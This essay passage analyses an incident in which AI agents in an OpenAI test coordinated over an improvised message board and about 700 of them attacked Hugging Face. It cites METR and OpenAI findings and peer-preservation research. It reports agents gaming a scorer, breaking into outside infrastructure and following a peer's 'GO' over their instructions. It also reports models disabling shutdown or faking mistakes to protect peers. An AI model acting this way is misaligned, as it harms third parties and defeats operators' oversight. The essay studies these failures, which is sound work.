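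About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems. OpenAI had let two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

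METR looked at the reasons 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. These come from each agent's chain of thought, the running notes a model produces before it acts, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
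| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. Most evidently joined because of the test, and comparatively few to help one another.

These counts are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasons and had no time to check the results closely. METR warns that the model often took on the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under inspection, which made it closer to the agents it reviewed than a forest supervisor who had once been a ranger was to his rangers.

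The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' efforts had not improved their scores.

### Task, messages or shared dispositions

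Whether an agent took part depended largely on its task. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a way to pass without a real solution, so they had good reason to work together.

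But an agent given an impossible task could have stopped or reported the problem instead of breaking into another company's computers. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some noted that they had no obvious way to reach anyone, which is partly a fault in OpenAI's test setup.

Messages on the board explain when agents joined the attack better than the task does. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent posted a method that worked, and within hours participation passed 90 percent. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. But these agents had chosen to use the board, so agents in general might have been harder to persuade.

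Sometimes a single message was enough to sway an agent. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its task did not cover attacking real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. This is the closest the case comes to capture, since the agent followed the wishes of those around it against its instructions. The agent's equivalent of a ranger's local community was other instances, most of them running on the same model.

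Shared dispositions explain why the agents looked for one another. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes some of them generalized this to improvised channels. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the internal model. The agents also reacted alike. METR noticed that they understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, and suggested that instances of the same or similar models might share the missing context.

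The dispositions did not produce the same behaviour everywhere. Only a small fraction of the agents launched ever found the board, and OpenAI quotes some that saw what was happening there and declined to take part. This looks more like the model that gives way only in a drought than like the 10 biased agents or the 200, since the behaviour appeared mainly where the task was impossible and the agent was allowed to use a lot of computing on it. Testing the same model on solvable tasks would probably have revealed very little.

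In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses for its coding product could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 percent of its level in research tests. Those experiments presumably used other models, because OpenAI had locked the internal one away. If the result holds for a model like the internal one, an operator can restrain a shared disposition in all his agents at once without replacing any of them.

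OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The company benefits from calling the combination rare, but its explanation is plausible. Impossible tasks led agents to search for workarounds, and their training made them persistent and quick to cooperate. Messages then turned many separate attempts to cheat into one attack. This account is an inference, because nobody ran the same tasks without a message board or gave the same board to an unrelated model.

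### Three replacements in the same case

Neither investigation considered rotation, but something close to it happened in July. Agents had been leaving one another notes in OpenAI's internal store of software packages since May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store after an outage, which erased the notes, and the next day it restarted its tests with new agents. These were the same model with an empty memory. METR dates the first new records to about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the following day agents were leaving messages again. A few hours later another agent, unaware of these messages, set up the board that most of the others came to use.

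Clearing the memory therefore held off the behaviour for less than a day for OpenAI. The new agents had the same tasks and the same package store, so the job may have prompted the behaviour as much as the model did. OpenAI had also trained the internal model while the earlier notes were in use, so the model could already have had the habit.

An agent that is replaced can still influence its successor through the notes it leaves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had founded the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran down. The successor had the same task and asked for the notes. According to METR, it took its predecessor's word that one piece of code needed no further checking. It also inherited the mistaken belief about the scorer. The successor then sent out hundreds of assignments, and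 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had at some point received work that traced back to it.

A larger turnover came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. By then, all eleven agents it counted as the attack's main coordinators had gone. Activity fell, but the board remained, and a later group of agents found it and adopted a method the earlier ones had devised for proving who had written a message. The later group inherited customs from agents they had never dealt with, much as each new ranger at Jemez inherited the Sandovals.

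The attack was not a fair test of whether using a different model would have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part, but they came from the same company as the internal model and worked beside a much larger number of agents running on it. METR adds that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so switching suppliers might not have stopped the behavior.

### Whether "loyalty" is the right word

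By Simon's test, a person identifies with a group if he weighs his options by what they do for the group. A few agents met this test. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to learn something for the rest. One reasoned that the sacrifice was sensible because its own prospects were "already near zero". Other agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, so many of those who gave up their tasks had little to lose.

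The AI agents' loyalty, if it was loyalty, was to other agents rather than to OpenAI, whereas a ranger in the 1950s could usually serve both the corps and headquarters at once.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, took steps to protect another model, such as disabling a shutdown process or deliberately making mistakes. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt had not mentioned protecting peers. Some models altered a peer's scores only when they thought nobody was watching. That looks more like solidarity than a shared mistake, though the models could also be imitating what people do for colleagues in the texts they learned from.

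Shared mistakes can explain much apparent favouritism between models. When Kim and colleagues had models mark one another's answers, the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A model that makes the same mistake as the one it is marking will mark that mistake as correct, whether or not it recognizes the other model as related.

"Shared dispositions" is therefore a safer term than "loyalty" for what agents of one deploying system have in common, since "loyalty" fits only where an agent gives something up for the others. An operator has to know which is present because the two are not detected in the same way. Checking answers against a reliable key will expose a shared mistake, but an agent that protects its peers may behave well for as long as it thinks somebody is checking. If that tendency comes from the model, replacing the agent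 with another instance of the same model will not remove it.
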